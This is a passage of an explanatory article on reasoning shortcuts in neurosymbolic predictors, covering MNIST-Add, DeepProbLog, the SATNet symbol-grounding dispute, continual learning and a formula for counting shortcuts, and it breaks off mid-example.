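# Reasoning shortcuts in neurosymbolic learning

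## What neurosymbolic predictors are and what a reasoning shortcut is

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic methods, which reason with explicit rules. Neurosymbolic predictors are a family of these systems that work in two stages. First, a neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into named properties called concepts, like "there is a red light" or "this digit is a 4". Then rules turn the concepts into an answer, called the label. A reasoning shortcut is a failure specific to this design, in which the predictor outputs correct labels that fit the rules but infers them from wrong concepts.

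The predictor has two stages because people write traffic rules in terms of lights and pedestrians, which the model must first identify from the pixels of an image. The first stage, the concept extractor, maps an input x to a probability distribution p(c | x), where the concept vector c assigns a value to every concept. The second stage, the inference layer β, derives the label y from the concepts using a set of rules called the knowledge, K, which a person normally supplies in advance.

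Training the extractor would be routine if every example came with its true concepts. But annotating concepts is expensive, since someone would have to mark every light, lane marking and obstacle in each dashcam frame. Most neurosymbolic training sets therefore contain only inputs and labels. The concepts are latent variables, intermediate quantities whose true values are not given in the training data.

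### Adding up the ways to reach a label

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task that researchers have used most to study the design, now usually called MNIST-Add. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Each MNIST-Add example is a pair of these images, labeled only with the sum of their digits, a number from 0 to 18. The concepts are the two digits, c₁ and c₂, and the knowledge is the definition of addition, y = c₁ + c₂.

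A probabilistic predictor computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept vectors that lead to it:

p(y | x; K) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every c that is consistent with y under K.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of work on reasoning shortcuts, also includes a normalising constant, which equals 1 whenever each concept vector determines exactly one label, as two digits determine their sum. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of log p(y | x; K) over the training examples and does not change the rules.

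Suppose the two images show a 3 and a 5, in that order. A half-trained network gives the first image probability 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and gives the second 0.7 of being a 5 and 0.3 of being a 3. If the model treats the two readings as independent, the probability of a pair is the product of its parts. Two pairs with non-zero probability add up to 8: (3, 5), with 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and (5, 3), with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The label 8 therefore has probability 0.62, while 6 has 0.24 and 10 has 0.14. Since 8 is the correct label, the next training step raises its probability by moving the first image further towards 3 and the second further towards 5, the readings that are already more probable.

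If the network had initially favoured (5, 3) over (3, 5), the same step would have moved it towards (5, 3). The label 8 gets probability 1 when all the probability is on (3, 5), (5, 3), (4, 4) or (0, 8), so one example cannot distinguish between these pairs. Many examples might, because a network that has to handle 3 + 5 must also handle 3 + 1 and 3 + 9.

The hope seems to have been justified in the original experiments. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a model on sums of single digits, then changed a small part of the program and tested it on three-digit numbers, where it lost only a little accuracy. They presented this reuse as a main advantage, writing that the learned network could serve "arbitrary tasks involving digits". That claim depends on the network having learned the digits, but the training objective measures only whether the sums are correct.

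### Four ways of using the rules

Research on reasoning shortcuts has focused on four architectures. DeepProbLog extends the probabilistic logic programming language ProbLog with "neural predicates", statements whose probabilities come from a neural network. It computes label probabilities with the formula above and gives probability zero to any label that contradicts the rules. Because the number of concept vectors grows exponentially with the number of concepts, DeepProbLog first compiles the rules into a compact circuit that makes the sum faster to compute.

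The Semantic Loss uses the same sum in a training penalty, −log Σ p(c | x), where the sum is over the concept vectors consistent with the correct label. The penalty is zero when all the probability lies on such vectors, and it is added to an ordinary loss on the labels during training. At test time, a neural network outputs the label directly, without using the rules.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic also turns "and", "or" and "not" into arithmetic on those degrees. Training raises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label together satisfy the rules. At test time the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that fits them best.

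Abductive Learning works backwards from the correct label to find the concept vector that is consistent with it and closest to the network's current guess, then trains the network on that vector as though it were a true annotation. If distance is measured by the number of digits changed, a guess of (3, 3) with a label of 8 is equally close to (3, 5) and (5, 3), so the correction can be as ambiguous as the original example.

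Once the concepts are certain, all four architectures predict the same label. For example, if the extractor puts all its probability on 2 and 3, each predicts the label 5. For the Semantic Loss, this holds only if training has brought the penalty to zero, because its labels come from a network rather than from the rules. While the concepts are uncertain, the architectures spread probability over the labels differently, so they give the network different training signals.

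Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) proved in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that, when each concept vector determines one label, any assignment of definite concepts that is optimal for DeepProbLog is also optimal for the Semantic Loss and for Logic Tensor Networks, even if the assignment is wrong. Switching between these architectures may change how often training ends in a wrong assignment, but that assignment remains optimal.

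### Driving scenes

BDD-OIA is the usual realistic counterpart to toy problems such as summing digits. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced the data set in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, building it from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. They thought existing driving data was too easy because cars simply move forward for long stretches, so they kept only scenes with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. This left 22,924 five-second clips. Crowd workers marked one or more possible actions per scene from a list of four (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right). They also marked which of 21 explanations applied. Three explanations concern moving forward (a green light, traffic to follow, a clear road), six concern stopping, including a red light and a person in the way, and each of the two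 turns has six of its own.

Xu and colleagues intended the explanations as extra supervision. They argued that a network has a much easier problem if it learns to slow down because the light is red than if it learns only to slow down. Neurosymbolic researchers instead treat the 21 explanations as binary concepts and write rules that map them to the four actions. In the standard setting, they train on the actions alone, so they can use the concept annotations to check what the network has learned.

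In this form the inputs are single dashcam frames. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) lists about 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 4,500 for testing. Some rules relate actions to each other (a vehicle that stops does not move forward) or concepts to each other (a clear road means no obstacle). Others derive actions from concepts. For example, the vehicle turns left if something permits it, such as a left-turn lane or a car ahead turning left, and no obstacle, solid line or other condition forbids it.

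Most explanations of reasoning shortcuts use a smaller version of the task with three binary concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) and one label (go or stop). The knowledge is a single rule that the vehicle must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. The green light has no effect on the label. If the extractor assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and we again treat the two as independent, the probability of stopping is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

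### Right label, wrong concept

Pedestrians and red lights have the same effect in this rule, so the network can confuse them without changing the rule's output. The four possible situations appear below with three ways of assigning the concepts. The first way is correct, the second reports every pedestrian as a red light, and the third swaps the two names.

| What the scene contains | Correct concepts | Pedestrians reported as red lights | Names exchanged | Label in all three cases |
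|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Both | Both | Red light | Both | Stop |

The second and third assignments are reasoning shortcuts. Informally, a predictor has a reasoning shortcut when it gives accurate labels that comply with the knowledge but attaches the wrong meanings to its concepts. The formal definition came in 2023, together with a way of counting shortcuts. The second assignment is a collapse, which gives different scenes the same concepts. The third is a swap, which keeps the scenes distinct but gives them the wrong names. Harnad's 1990 account of symbol grounding, the problem of how symbols get their meaning, contains a similar distinction between discriminating and identifying, which Marconato and colleagues take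 up in their overview. Discriminating means giving different things different symbols, and identifying means giving each thing the right symbol. A predictor that learns a swap discriminates between scenes without identifying them, while one that learns a collapse discriminates only as much as the label requires.

Some reasoning shortcuts come from too little data. The same overview gives a tiny version of MNIST-Add with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right (3 + 6 and 1 + 4), but further sums would expose the error. More data would not help with the pedestrian and red light example, because the table above already covers every combination of the two. More street scenes would only repeat its four rows, and the shortcut would still give the correct label in each. The rule is correct and the labels are not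 noisy, but the rule does not contain the information needed to tell the two concepts apart.

Reasoning shortcuts can be worse when the labels constrain the network's predictions less. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker variant of the digit task, with three images and no numerical label, only the requirement that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that outputs 0 for every image always satisfies this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0.

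These errors are easy to overlook because the concepts already have names. In ordinary logic programming, a predicate called "pedestrian" means pedestrian because the programmer uses it that way throughout. In a neurosymbolic predictor, the name appears in the rules, but its meaning depends on when the network activates it, which training on labels constrains only indirectly. Even when a shortcut is possible, the network might learn the intended concepts, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Trained models do learn shortcuts on BDD-OIA and other tasks.

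### How this differs from ordinary shortcut learning

Machine-learning researchers also use "shortcut" for a more familiar problem, in which a model relies on an input feature that happens to accompany the right answer. In a well-known case, roughly one in five horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, has a watermark in the lower left corner (*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, 2020). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) showed that one image classifier relied on this watermark. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in a picture after the watermark was edited out, and it classified a sports car as a horse after the watermark was pasted onto the car's picture.

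Unlike that classifier, which relied on the wrong part of the picture, a predictor with a reasoning shortcut may rely on the right part. When a pedestrian in the road is the reason to stop, the network responds to the pedestrian but passes this response to the rules as a red light. The usual advice for watermarks, to collect horse pictures without them, therefore has no equivalent in the small driving task, where no additional scene breaks the link between pedestrians and the red-light concept.

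Reasoning shortcuts and ordinary shortcuts are both hard to spot from accuracy alone, and both can cause failures when conditions change. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that selective sampling, which produces many ordinary shortcuts, can also produce reasoning shortcuts, as when a digit task leaves out most pairs of digits. In research on question answering, the term "reasoning shortcut" refers to a different phenomenon, in which models answer multi-step questions by matching keywords and skip the intermediate steps. It differs because it involves no fixed rules whose symbols could take on the wrong meaning.

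### What a shortcut damages

A reasoning shortcut does not reduce label accuracy, at least on data like the training data. The network that reads 3 as 1 and 5 as 6 gets both of its training sums right, but given a 3 and a 5 it outputs 7 instead of 8. In the small driving task, training covers every combination, so the labels stay correct as long as the rule stays the same.

Marconato and colleagues state in the overview that reasoning shortcuts also have no effect on compliance with the rules. Predictors such as DeepProbLog choose a label that fits the predicted concepts, whatever those concepts are. This guarantees only that the label is consistent with the predicted concepts, which may or may not match what is on the street.

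The ambulance example from the 2023 paper shows how wide that gap can be. The extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights is reused in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that the ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When someone steps into the road during an emergency, the extractor reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the rule permits the ambulance to go and it drives towards the person. Every step of the inference is valid, and the extractor had a perfect record on the task it was trained for. An extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights causes the same failure, and also stops the ambulance at red lights when there is no pedestrian.

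Reusing concepts in later tasks is one of the main reasons for having separate concepts. If engineers later fine-tune the driving model on a task where stop signs also mean stop, the network may add stop signs to a red-light concept that already contains pedestrians. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out that every rule holds during training, and the error appears only when a later task reuses the concepts.

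Reasoning shortcuts also make explanations less reliable, even if nobody reuses any part of the model. A neurosymbolic predictor can list the concepts that led to its decision, and people can use the list to judge whether to trust the decision. When there is a pedestrian, the affected model stops and reports a red light as the reason. This accurately describes the symbolic step, since the rule did fire on the red-light concept, but it gives the passenger false information about the road.

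Formal verification is a more technical and perhaps more worrying case, because its results look like proofs. An engineer may want to prove that a vehicle always stops when a pedestrian is on the road. Neurosymbolic verification translates the driving model into logical formulas and uses a trained concept extractor, possibly from a third party, to define "pedestrian". If that extractor has a shortcut, the proof may succeed but apply to the wrong objects. Marra and colleagues treat shared meaning as a precondition of any such guarantee, because a model can provably satisfy its specification and still fail to do what the user wanted.

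According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, shortcuts do not make a predictor unusable. A shortcut does no harm if the only goal is accurate labels that comply with the rules, and neither the rules nor the kind of data will change. For example, a model that only has to report sums can mislabel the digits as long as the sums are correct. But much of the appeal of neurosymbolic models, as *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) observes, rests on concepts that people can trust enough to reuse, verify and explain, and a shortcut is a serious problem for those purposes.

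Whether a confusion matters can also depend on which concepts the model confuses. Confusing two kinds of obstacle may never matter to a car that has to stop for both, but confusing a pedestrian with a red light matters as soon as some vehicle is allowed to pass one but not the other.

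## 2018 to early 2023: Early cases of right answers from wrong symbols

Several papers from 2018 to early 2023 describe networks that learned the wrong symbols, usually in experiments about something else. Early work on neurosymbolic predictors assumed, mostly without saying so, that correct rules and enough labelled examples would force a network's symbols to take their intended meanings. For example, if the rules define addition and every sum must be correct, the digit network would seemingly have to learn the digits.

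The symbol grounding problem is older than these systems. In his 1990 paper, Stevan Harnad compared a program that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The program's symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. Harnad's criticism applied only to symbolic AI, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he hoped a hybrid with neural networks would answer it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises his proposal, in which sensory processing sorts inputs into categories, these ground a small set of elementary symbols, and all other symbols are combinations of those. A neurosymbolic predictor has much the same structure, but when it trains on labels alone, its categories are tied to the world only through their effect on the label.

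### Digits, coins and cards in DeepProbLog

The first results were encouraging. In 2018, Manhaeve and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on digit sums and on a game with a coin and two urns of coloured balls. The player wins if the two drawn balls have the same colour, or if the coin shows heads and at least one ball is red. One network classified the coin, which was represented by an MNIST image (even digits for heads, odd digits for tails), and another classified the colours. The training examples recorded only the outcome of the game. After five passes through 256 examples, the model predicted all 64 test games correctly, and both networks had learned the intended coin sides and colours.

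A longer version of the paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019), added support. A digit network trained on single-digit sums reached 93.4% accuracy on two-digit sums with no further training, compared with 95.2% for a model trained on two-digit sums directly. But this version also contains three experiments in which the symbols were wrong.

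One of these used the three-image digit task from the previous section, and the network quickly learned to read every image as 0. To prevent this, Manhaeve and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

λ × [1 − H(p̄)]

Here p̄ is the average of the network's output distributions over a batch of training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, scaled to run from 0, when one digit has all the probability, to 1, when all ten digits have equal shares. A network that reads every image as 0 gets the full penalty, λ. If it reads half the images as 0 and half as 1, H is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, and the penalty falls to about 0.70λ. The penalty reaches zero when the network uses all ten digits equally often. Because H is computed from the averaged distribution, the network can be certain about each image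 and still keep the penalty low, as long as different images get different digits.

The network still collapsed to 0 with λ = 2, sometimes found the right digits with λ = 4, and always found them with λ = 8. Manhaeve and colleagues described the term as a way to encourage exploration early in training and thought it could be dropped once the network had learned enough.

The penalty had to rule out only one wrong solution in this task. Let f(n) be the digit that the network reports for images of n, and suppose that the training data include every possible sum. Then 0 + 0 = 0 requires f(0) = 0, and adding 1 repeatedly gives f(n) = n × f(1). Since f(9) cannot be larger than 9, f(1) must be 1 or 0. If it is 1, every digit is correct. If it is 0, the network reads every image as 0, which is the collapse that the penalty was meant to prevent.

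The second experiment had more solutions. Each input was a synthetic picture of two coins, labeled "same" or "different". Two networks each had to pick one coin and classify it as heads or tails. Manhaeve and colleagues expected four equally valid outcomes, because the networks can swap coins and can also both swap the names "heads" and "tails". They trained the model 100 times in each of several conditions, adding a few examples that also correctly labeled one coin as heads or tails.

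| Extra examples with a coin's side labelled | Intended solution | Another valid solution | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Without extra labels, 44 runs solved the task and 11 of them found the intended solution, the one in four expected by chance. The entropy penalty was active throughout, at a low weight of 0.25. A higher weight would not have helped the model assign the names correctly, because swapping "heads" and "tails" leaves the predictions just as evenly spread when both sides are equally common.

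The third experiment was a simplified poker game with jacks, queens, kings and aces. The model saw pictures of both players' cards and learned from the probabilities of a win, loss or draw. In four of the ten runs, the trained network misclassified cards, even though a tenth of the examples were also labelled with the shared card on the table. In some of these runs it swapped queens and aces, and in others it classified both queens and kings as kings. These may not have been reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because swapping queens and aces changes which hands win, and the paper does not report how accurately these four runs predicted the outcomes.

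Marconato and colleagues include entropy maximisation among the remedies in their overview, and researchers tested it more widely in 2023.

### The SATNet dispute

A more public dispute concerned a system that learns its rules as well as its symbols. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a neural network layer that approximately solves MAXSAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables to satisfy as many logical clauses as possible. The clauses are adjustable weights, so the layer can learn the rules of a puzzle from solved examples. After training on 9,000 solved Sudoku grids, it correctly completed 98.3% of new ones.

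Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers with MNIST images and put a digit-reading network in front of the SATNet layer. The combined model solved 63.2% of the test puzzles, close to the ceiling of about 74.8% that they calculated. That ceiling is the chance that a network with 99.2% accuracy on single digits reads every filled cell in a puzzle correctly, given an average of 36.2 filled cells. The paper described the training as "fully end-to-end" and received an honourable mention for best paper at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning. If the model had learned the digits and the rules together from puzzles alone, it would have solved a hard case of symbol grounding.

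*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the digit network had received digit labels after all. The training loss compared the whole output grid with the solution, including the cells already filled in the puzzle, which SATNet copies to its output unchanged. When the puzzle consists of numbers, comparing these cells has no effect on training, because the copies are always correct. When it consists of images, SATNet copies the digit network's guesses, so the loss compares each guess with the correct digit and trains the network as an ordinary digit classifier.

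The test removed the filled cells from the loss and repeated training from ten random starting points. The change made no difference on number puzzles. On image puzzles, accuracy fell to 0% on both training and test data, and the digit network never classified digits better than chance. Even when the loss included the filled cells, which leaked the digit labels, eight of the ten runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the digit network learned to read digits before the SATNet layer began to solve puzzles.

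The corrected model also got the puzzles wrong, so this was a failure to learn any usable symbols, not a reasoning shortcut. The case undermined the assumption that right answers imply grounded symbols, because the original success had depended on digit labels provided by accident.

Chang and colleagues also proposed a much easier test. A network sorts single MNIST images into ten symbols, and the SATNet layer learns a one-to-one map from these symbols to ten outputs. The layer can undo any consistent relabelling, so the network only has to give each digit a different symbol. With a learning rate of 0.001 for both parts, SATNet averaged 19.9% accuracy, and nine of ten runs were no better than chance. Replacing SATNet with two ordinary neural layers gave an average of 72.1%. With SATNet, making the digit network learn a hundred times more slowly raised accuracy to 96.3%, and changes to that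 network's optimiser and output layer brought it to 99.1%. However, none of the models they tested could solve visual Sudoku, and Chang and colleagues concluded that grounding symbols without intermediate labels would probably stay out of reach "without a significant breakthrough".

A year later, Topan, Rolnick and Si proposed a fix in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021). They prevented leaks by using solutions that list only the cells missing from the puzzle. Before training on any puzzles, they clustered the digit images with InfoGAN, a generative network that needs no labels and groups MNIST digits by value with about 95% accuracy. They then trained a digit classifier to reproduce the clusters.

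The clusters have not yet been matched to digits, so cluster 4 might contain the sevens. Topan and colleagues therefore trained the SATNet layer with a loss that compares the predicted positions of every cluster with the labelled positions of every digit, and rewards the best match for each. This loss is lowest when the predictions equal the solution except for a renaming of the digits, and the best matches show which digit each cluster represents. Once these matches stopped changing, they fixed them and trained the whole model in the usual way. An optional "proofreader" layer, which makes small corrections to the symbols before they enter SATNet, improved the results slightly.

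The method raised accuracy on leak-free visual Sudoku from 0% to 64.8%, about the level originally claimed. Topan and colleagues said they had solved the symbol grounding problem for this task, which seems fair. But the method used the images to tell the digits apart and needed the puzzles only to label them. That works when examples of a concept look alike and differ visibly from everything else, as handwritten digits mostly do.

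### Two other problems called shortcuts

*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) studied a related but different fault, in which a model recognises concepts correctly but relies on the wrong ones. Its benchmark, CLEVR-Hans, contains scenes of simple objects in which some property accompanies the correct class during training but not in the test. Suppose that a class requires a large cube, and every large cube in the training images is grey. A model may correctly perceive grey and use it to decide the class. This is the horse-and-watermark problem at the level of concepts. A heat map would highlight the cube whether the model used its shape or its colour, but an explanation in symbols shows which one it used. A person can then penalise the unwanted concept and retrain the model. This remedy depends on the concepts having the right names, so it would not work if the model's "grey" meant "cube".

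The other problem arises when a network satisfies a logical constraint trivially. For example, developers might use the rule "if there is a pedestrian, the car stops" as an extra training signal on unlabeled images. An implication is false only when its premise is true and its conclusion is false. If the network gives probability p to a pedestrian and s to stopping, and we treat the two as independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − p(1 − s).

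With p = 0.6 and s = 0.3, this is 0.58. Raising s by 0.1, as the rule's author wants, increases it to 0.64, but lowering p by 0.1 increases it to 0.65. Training may therefore push the network towards predicting that there is no pedestrian. Once p reaches 0, the rule is fully satisfied whatever the car does.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, argued that existing methods tend to satisfy constraints vacuously in this way and so waste much of the knowledge in them. Their method adds variables for the logical connectives that record how the network satisfies a constraint, so that training can take this into account. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes constraints that a model meets trivially from cases where it gives the rules an unintended interpretation.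 In the small driving task from the previous section, the network can't satisfy the rules through a false premise. For a scene labelled "stop", it has to report a pedestrian or a red light, though it may report the wrong one. The digit network that reads everything as 0 has both problems.

### Why these looked like optimisation problems

It was reasonable to blame the training procedure, because the same model could succeed or fail depending on its random starting point, and a different learning rate, a stronger penalty or some pre-training often fixed the problem. Topan and colleagues attributed the difficulty of grounding to local optima, solutions that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. On this view, the correct symbols are the best solution, and training sometimes gets stuck before reaching them. Chang and colleagues warned that better optimisation would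 not be enough, but much of their practical advice still concerned how to configure SATNet.

In the coin experiment, this diagnosis fits the 56 runs that got stuck without finding a solution, but not the 33 that found a valid solution other than the intended one. Those 33 had nothing left to improve, because their answers were as good as those of the 11 runs that found the intended solution. The same is true of the three-image digit task without the entropy penalty. A network that reads every image as 0 satisfies every training example with probability 1, so its loss is zero, the same as that of a perfect digit reader. A better optimiser would find one of these solutions more reliably, but the loss would not favour the correct one.

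In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved that a DeepProbLog model reaches the highest possible likelihood exactly when, for every training example, it gives probability only to concepts consistent with the rules and the label. The true concepts meet this condition, but others may too. They illustrated this with a task that has only four pairs of digits, with sums of 6, 10, 10 and 12. Several readings of the digits give all four sums correctly, and in their experiments DeepProbLog learned a wrong one.

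## 2023: The problem gets a name, a definition and a count

The task with four pairs of digits came from research on continual learning, which studies how a model can learn a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. When a neural network trains on new data, it often gets much worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato and colleagues studied neurosymbolic predictors in this setting and named the failure they found a reasoning shortcut. Later in 2023, Marconato and a partly different team formally defined the term in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and worked out how to count the shortcuts in a task.

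### Concepts that stop working on the next task

In continual learning, the data and the rules can change from one task to the next, but the concepts keep their meaning. An image of a dog still shows a dog, whatever role dogs play in the current rules. A neurosymbolic predictor should have an advantage here because it maps concepts to labels with fixed rules, which it cannot forget.

The advantage appeared in a series of nine digit-sum tasks. The first task contained only pairs that add up to 0 or 1, the next only sums of 2 or 3, and so on, so small digits disappeared from the training data. Marconato and colleagues combined each model with Dark Experience Replay (DER), a standard method that stores a limited number of old examples with the model's old outputs and trains the model to keep reproducing those outputs. With DER, DeepProbLog finished with an average label accuracy of 68.3% over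 all nine tasks, without any concept labels. A comparable network that had to learn the step from concepts to labels finished with 18.6%, even though a tenth of its training examples had concept labels.

That series doesn't allow reasoning shortcuts, but two others do. In CLE4EVR, each input is a computer-generated picture of two objects, and the model has to decide whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks has two colours and two shapes that appear in no other task. Suppose the first task contains red and grey objects, and the network learns both colours correctly. The second task contains green and blue objects. The network needs two different concepts to tell these apart, but it can use "red" for green and "grey" for blue.

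Replaying old examples does not reveal this error, because red and grey objects still get different concepts and the old labels remain correct. Only a picture with a red object next to a green one would reveal it, and no task contains one. To ensure that ten shapes get ten different concepts, the training data would need to include all 45 pairs of different shapes, but the five tasks include only one pair each.

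The other series, MNAdd-Shortcut, has two tasks. The first contains the four even pairs, 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, and the second contains all sums of odd digits. If f(n) is the digit that the network reports for images of n, the first task requires

f(0) + f(6) = 6,  f(4) + f(6) = 10,  f(2) + f(8) = 10,  f(4) + f(8) = 12.

These four equations have five unknowns, so they leave one value open. In the experiments, the network very often read 4 as 9, probably because the two look alike in handwriting. The equations then force it to read 6 as 1, 0 as 5, 8 as 3 and 2 as 7. The second task determines the odd digits but does not correct the even ones, so the network reads both 0 and 5 as 5, for example. Every even digit is off by five, and so is any sum of an even and an odd digit.

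### Rehearsing concepts

Marconato and colleagues proposed a remedy called COOL (for "concept-level continual learning"). It uses a small number of examples with concept labels to help the network learn the right concepts in each task. To preserve these concepts, COOL stores old examples with the concept probabilities the earlier model gave them, and penalises the current model for moving away from those probabilities. DER works in much the same way but uses the model's final outputs, which can stay the same while the concepts change.

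A bound on the loss supports this design. The average loss over all tasks so far is at most a weighted sum of the current model's loss on the new task, the old model's loss on the old tasks, and a constant times the total change in concept probabilities on the old examples. So if the old model did well and the concept probabilities have hardly changed, the new model must still do well on the old tasks. The bound holds no matter how the rules differ between tasks.

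The table gives accuracies in percent after the last task. The final column shows label accuracy on combinations absent from training, such as an odd digit with an even one or a red object with a pink one.

| Series | Examples with concept labels | Method | Labels | Concepts | Labels, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 0% | DER | 41.4 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 0% | COOL | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
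| MNAdd-Shortcut | 1% | DER | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 |
| MNAdd-Shortcut | 1% | COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| CLE4EVR | 0% | DER | 77.7 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
| CLE4EVR | 0% | COOL | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| CLE4EVR | 1% | DER | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| CLE4EVR | 1% | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

One percent is about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects. Raising the share to 10% improved COOL's results only slightly. With no concept labels, COOL did about as badly as DER, because rehearsal preserves whatever concepts the network has, including wrong ones.

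With 1% of concept labels on MNAdd-Shortcut, DER had a concept accuracy of 49.3%, about what a network would get by reading every odd digit correctly and every even digit incorrectly. DER also had higher label accuracy than COOL on the training tasks, so anyone choosing between them on that measure would have picked the model that fails on almost every new combination.

The likelihood theorem in the same paper implies that the shifted even digits score exactly as well as the true ones, so the error could not be detected from the labels. But the theorem does not show how many wrong solutions a task has, or what they have in common.

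### The formal definition

In their NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues defined a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training set but differs from the true one. This definition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes, which lower the likelihood, so better training can remove them.

Shortcuts are hard to count in this form because a concept distribution is a function of images, and there are endlessly many images. The solution is to describe the network by how it maps true concepts to predicted ones. For each vector g of ground-truth concepts, averaging the network's predictions over all images with those concepts gives α(g), a probability distribution over concept vectors. The function α is called the concept remapping. If the network recognises everything correctly, α is the identity, which sends each g to itself.

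In the definition as Marconato and colleagues revised it for their overview, a reasoning shortcut is a remapping α that some learnable extractor can produce and that satisfies

α ≠ identity, yet β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

Here β is the inference layer, and the support is the set of ground-truth combinations that occur in the training data. In the small driving task, for example, α can map "pedestrian only" to "red light only", because β gives "stop" for both.

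Because of the words "in the support", the revised definition also covers a network that recognises every combination in the training data correctly and fails only on combinations it has never seen. Its remapping still differs from the identity, so it counts as a reasoning shortcut. The overview uses a separate term, "shortcut predictor", for a model that gets the concepts wrong on training inputs. If the training data contain every possible combination, all reasoning shortcuts come from shortcut predictors.

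Taken literally, the definition is also very strict about probabilities. A network that gives the right digit a probability of 0.97 does not match a true distribution that gives it 1. In an appendix to the continual-learning paper, Marconato and colleagues suggested a looser standard, under which a model has the right concepts if its most probable concept vector is correct for every input. Concept accuracy measures work similarly.

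### The counting formula

Some shortcuts are deterministic, meaning that α sends each ground-truth combination to a single concept vector with probability 1. If the number of concepts is finite, so is the number of such maps, and it is possible to check them one by one. Marconato and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions the number of deterministic shortcuts is

Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support} − 1, summed over every α in 𝒜.

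𝒜 is the set of deterministic maps that the extractor can learn. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the maps that give the correct label throughout the training data. The identity always passes this test, and subtracting 1 removes it. (The original theorem counts all the deterministic optima, including the identity.) Any result above zero means a network could fit every label with wrong concepts.

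The formula needs no images or trained network because, on the training inputs, each deterministic map corresponds to exactly one deterministic extractor that treats all images with the same true concepts alike. Researchers can therefore count the shortcuts in a small task before training, and later software does this for larger tasks. The count is the same for all four of the architectures they usually study, since these agree on the label whenever the concepts are certain.

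The assumptions describe an idealised task in which the rules are correct and the label depends on the input only through the true concepts. Every input has one definite set of concepts, so no image is ambiguous between a 1 and a 7. The original paper modelled this by generating each image from its concepts and a "style", such as someone's handwriting, through a process that loses no information about either. Each concept vector leads to exactly one label. The training data are unlimited but come only from the support, and training reaches the highest possible likelihood.

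According to the overview, MNIST-Add and BDD-OIA both have definite concepts and a single correct output for each concept vector. This assumption seems safe for digits but more of a simplification for dashcam frames, where a pedestrian may be a few dark pixels. No real network reaches the highest likelihood exactly, so the count describes where perfect training could end.

### Counting the readings of two sums

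The tiny digit task with only two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, is small enough to count by hand. The network reads each image separately and uses the same classifier for both positions, so it has to give every 4 the same name wherever it appears. As before, let f(n) be the digit it reports for images of n. Both labels are correct whenever

f(4) + f(5) = 9 and f(3) + f(2) = 5.

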